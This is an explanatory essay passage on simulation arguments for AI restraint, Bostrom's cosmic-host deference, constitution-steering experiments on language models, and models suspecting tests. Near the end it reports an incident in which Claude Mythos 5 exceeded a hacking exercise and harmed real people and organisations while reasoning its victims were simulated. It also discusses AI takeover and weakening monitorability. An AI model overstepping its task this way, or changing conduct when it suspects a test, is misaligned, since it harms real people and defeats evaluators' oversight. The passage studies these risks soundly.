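Soares expects a superintelligence to be able to tell the real world from a simulation. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation we could run, and the way a real stock market responds to a superintelligent trader may be very hard to fake. This is a good objection to simulations we might build now, but the simulators in Matolcsi's plan have the resources of many galaxies. They could interfere with the AI's senses or even its thinking, or let life evolve on a real planet and watch.

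Soares and Matolcsi argued longest over a subtler version of the objection. Simulators have to guess what worlds with misaligned AIs are like, and Soares thinks nearly all their guesses will be wrong. If the AI's own history is 1,000 times as common among real worlds as among simulated ones, the odds that it is simulated change from two to one in favour to 500 to one against. Matolcsi replies that the AI doesn't know which histories are common among real worlds either. The strength of gravity on its planet and the number of eyes its makers have are equally surprising to it whether the planet is real or simulated, so it should still put the probability that it is simulated at 2/3.

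Matolcsi seems to be right if the AI can't tell natural histories from invented ones, because simulated AIs still outnumber unsimulated ones two to one. An AI that weights worlds by the length of the programs that generate them, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior, might agree with Soares. The two men discussed a $100 bet on which of them a panel of judges would support.

### Refusing to be swayed

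An AI might also ignore simulators as a matter of policy. Soares argues that agents with a sound decision theory don't give in to threats, because giving in attracts more threats. This is a serious problem for Nelson's plan, in which he switches off the copy to influence the original. Matolcsi says he is offering a trade, because for most goals an AI could have, it should be glad the simulations exist, and even an AI that refuses can be allowed to run on a server. Soares thinks the offer would still be a threat to an AI that cares about the average experience of all its copies. Such an AI might wish nobody had thought of the scheme, and could reasonably refuse to change its behaviour in response.

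An AI that refuses a good offer loses a benefit, whereas it may lose nothing by refusing a threat. But an AI that accepts every offer from simulators it has only imagined is in the same position as the victim of Yudkowsky's mugger, and whoever can describe the most generous simulators will control it. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thinks any attempt to fool young superintelligences is a bad plan, partly because adult ones may retaliate.

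Matolcsi doesn't claim that his plan would make an AI takeover safe. An AI in a hurry might kill many people while seizing power, even if it meant to spare the survivors. It might also not take arguments about simulation seriously. Soares thinks an AI is more likely to scan human brains and sell the copies to aliens it meets later, which he wouldn't count as sparing us. That trade would be simpler, and the AI would know that the buyers exist.

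### Building an AI that defers to a cosmic host

Matolcsi's plan is a fallback for when alignment fails. Bostrom, by contrast, recommends that we build AI that respects the wishes of other powerful agents. He wants any superintelligence we create to be a "good cosmic citizen" that follows the norms of the cosmic host as a well-brought-up adult follows those of their community. It would be cooperative and modest, use only its permitted share of resources for its own purposes, and perhaps help settle conflicts among the host's members.

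Bostrom's reasons are partly prudential, since the host may be able to affect our interests, and partly moral. Someone sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open has a reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it. He adds that if there are objective moral truths, we have little reason to think our species would know them better than minds that surpass us in almost every other subject. He also says it might be technically easier to give an AI modest appetites, or other qualities the host would like, than to align it fully with what humans want.

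An AI can't defer to agents it knows nothing about without first assuming something about what they want. If its evidence is as weak as earlier sections suggest, those assumptions will mostly determine its answer. Bostrom acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that without direct communication, one might think we can learn the host's moral opinions only by thinking about morality ourselves. He still considers it useful to imagine how things look to someone with a different evolutionary origin.

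The same problem arises over how much each member of the host counts. Bostrom lists several possible voting rules, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of energy, and says we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us. But the choice of rule can change what a deferential AI does, and humility doesn't help it choose. In the earlier example of 90 stay-at-home gardeners, nine historians and one expander with most of the resources, the gardeners win if each civilisation gets one vote, and the AI stays at home. If votes follow resources, the expander wins, and the AI may set off for other galaxies.

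This kind of deference is also hard for humans to supervise, because we can't check whether an AI has followed the host's instructions as we can with our own. An AI could defend almost any action as something the host would want, and a person could try to control the AI by persuading it that the host wants what they want. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than we are at working out the host's norms. That is plausible for any norms that follow from general facts about agents with goals, but a superintelligence may have no more evidence than we do about the rest.

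### Testing language models

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, published in March 2026, reports experiments on whether current language models can be steered towards this sort of deference. The project began with a constitution, a written statement of the values an AI should follow. Six imaginary delegates, including a Kantian, a virtue ethicist and a representative of the cosmic host, proposed changes to each clause. Language models then combined the results into new constitutions, including one that puts the probability that the host exists at 90% and another that puts it at 10%.

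The researcher gave each model a constitution and then 30 invented dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. The options were protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's presumed norms. The researcher ran most tests three times and compared the answers with those the model gave without a constitution.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% of the time with the 90% version. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 3 percentage points, from 7%. With the 10% constitution, Gemini's rate was 15 points lower than without a constitution.

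The researcher also wrote a shorter text that kept only the decision theory and left out aliens, simulations and the host. It asked the model to choose the policy it would want all similar agents to follow. With this text, Gemini's cosmic answers rose by 25 points, more than with the full constitution. This suggests that Gemini was responding to more than cosmic vocabulary. But the shorter text also left out a rule that gives absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference. In one dilemma involving trillions of suffering simulated beings, several models cited that rule as their reason for abandoning the cosmic option.

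In another test, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 29 points towards the evidential answers on puzzles where evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices. This is some further evidence that Gemini was following the argument, though it is hard to distinguish reasoning from imitating a text's style.

Three runs of 30 dilemmas give only 90 answers, so Claude's 3 points amount to about one dilemma and Gemini's 17 to about five. Language models also wrote the dilemmas and most of the constitutions, so the results may partly show how models respond to one another's fiction. A model that reads a constitution just before answering may also behave differently from one whose developers trained it on the same text. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro that month, and newer models have since replaced the other commercial ones in the study.

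None of the models received evidence about what a cosmic host wants. Their willingness to serve it depended on which text they had read and who had trained them, as one would expect if an AI without such evidence relies on its own assumptions. In a discussion between three models that had all read the 10% constitution, Gemini insisted the text said 90% and accused the others of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The researcher could not reproduce this later.

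The project has since added games that test whether a constitution changes what models do as well as what they say. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* includes a game called Simulation Stakes and a version of the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but a lone cooperator does badly. Other work tries to find where the open model Qwen3-32B internally chooses between evidential and causal reasoning, and to alter that choice directly.

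### Suspecting a test

Developers and governments test language models in artificial settings, so the models already have good reason to consider whether their surroundings are real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, examines models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute's tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

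A model that suspects it is being tested reasons much like a person who suspects they are in a simulation, but it has far better evidence, because testers certainly exist and publish their methods and aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and that an unguarded password appears in half of all tests but in only one in 10,000 real tasks. A model that finds such a password should be about 83% confident that it is in a test. Developers could measure every number in that calculation. They also know which tasks were tests, so they can check whether a model's suspicions are accurate, which nobody can do for human suspicions about simulators.

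Even so, a model can't work out how to behave just from knowing that it is probably in a test. One tester may want to know whether the model *can* break into a computer and another whether it will refrain, and the two tests could look identical to the model.

A security incident in July 2026 shows how badly this can go. In a hacking exercise, AISI had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in AISI's hacking tests, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

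Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated parts of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Anthropic capture relies on an AI becoming more careful when it suspects it is being simulated. In this incident, the model used the same suspicion as a reason to go ahead, since nobody would get hurt if the victims weren't real. The incident doesn't directly test Nelson's or Matolcsi's plan, because nobody had offered the model anything for restraint and its task was to get the data. But a model that believes it is simulated can become gentler or more reckless, depending on what it thinks its simulators want.

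Suspecting that the victims were simulated would not by itself have justified the attacks. A model that is 90% sure its victims are simulated still has a 10% chance of harming real people, which should be enough to stop it if it cares about them and stands to gain only a line of data. The belief may not have caused the attacks, either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that none of it is real.
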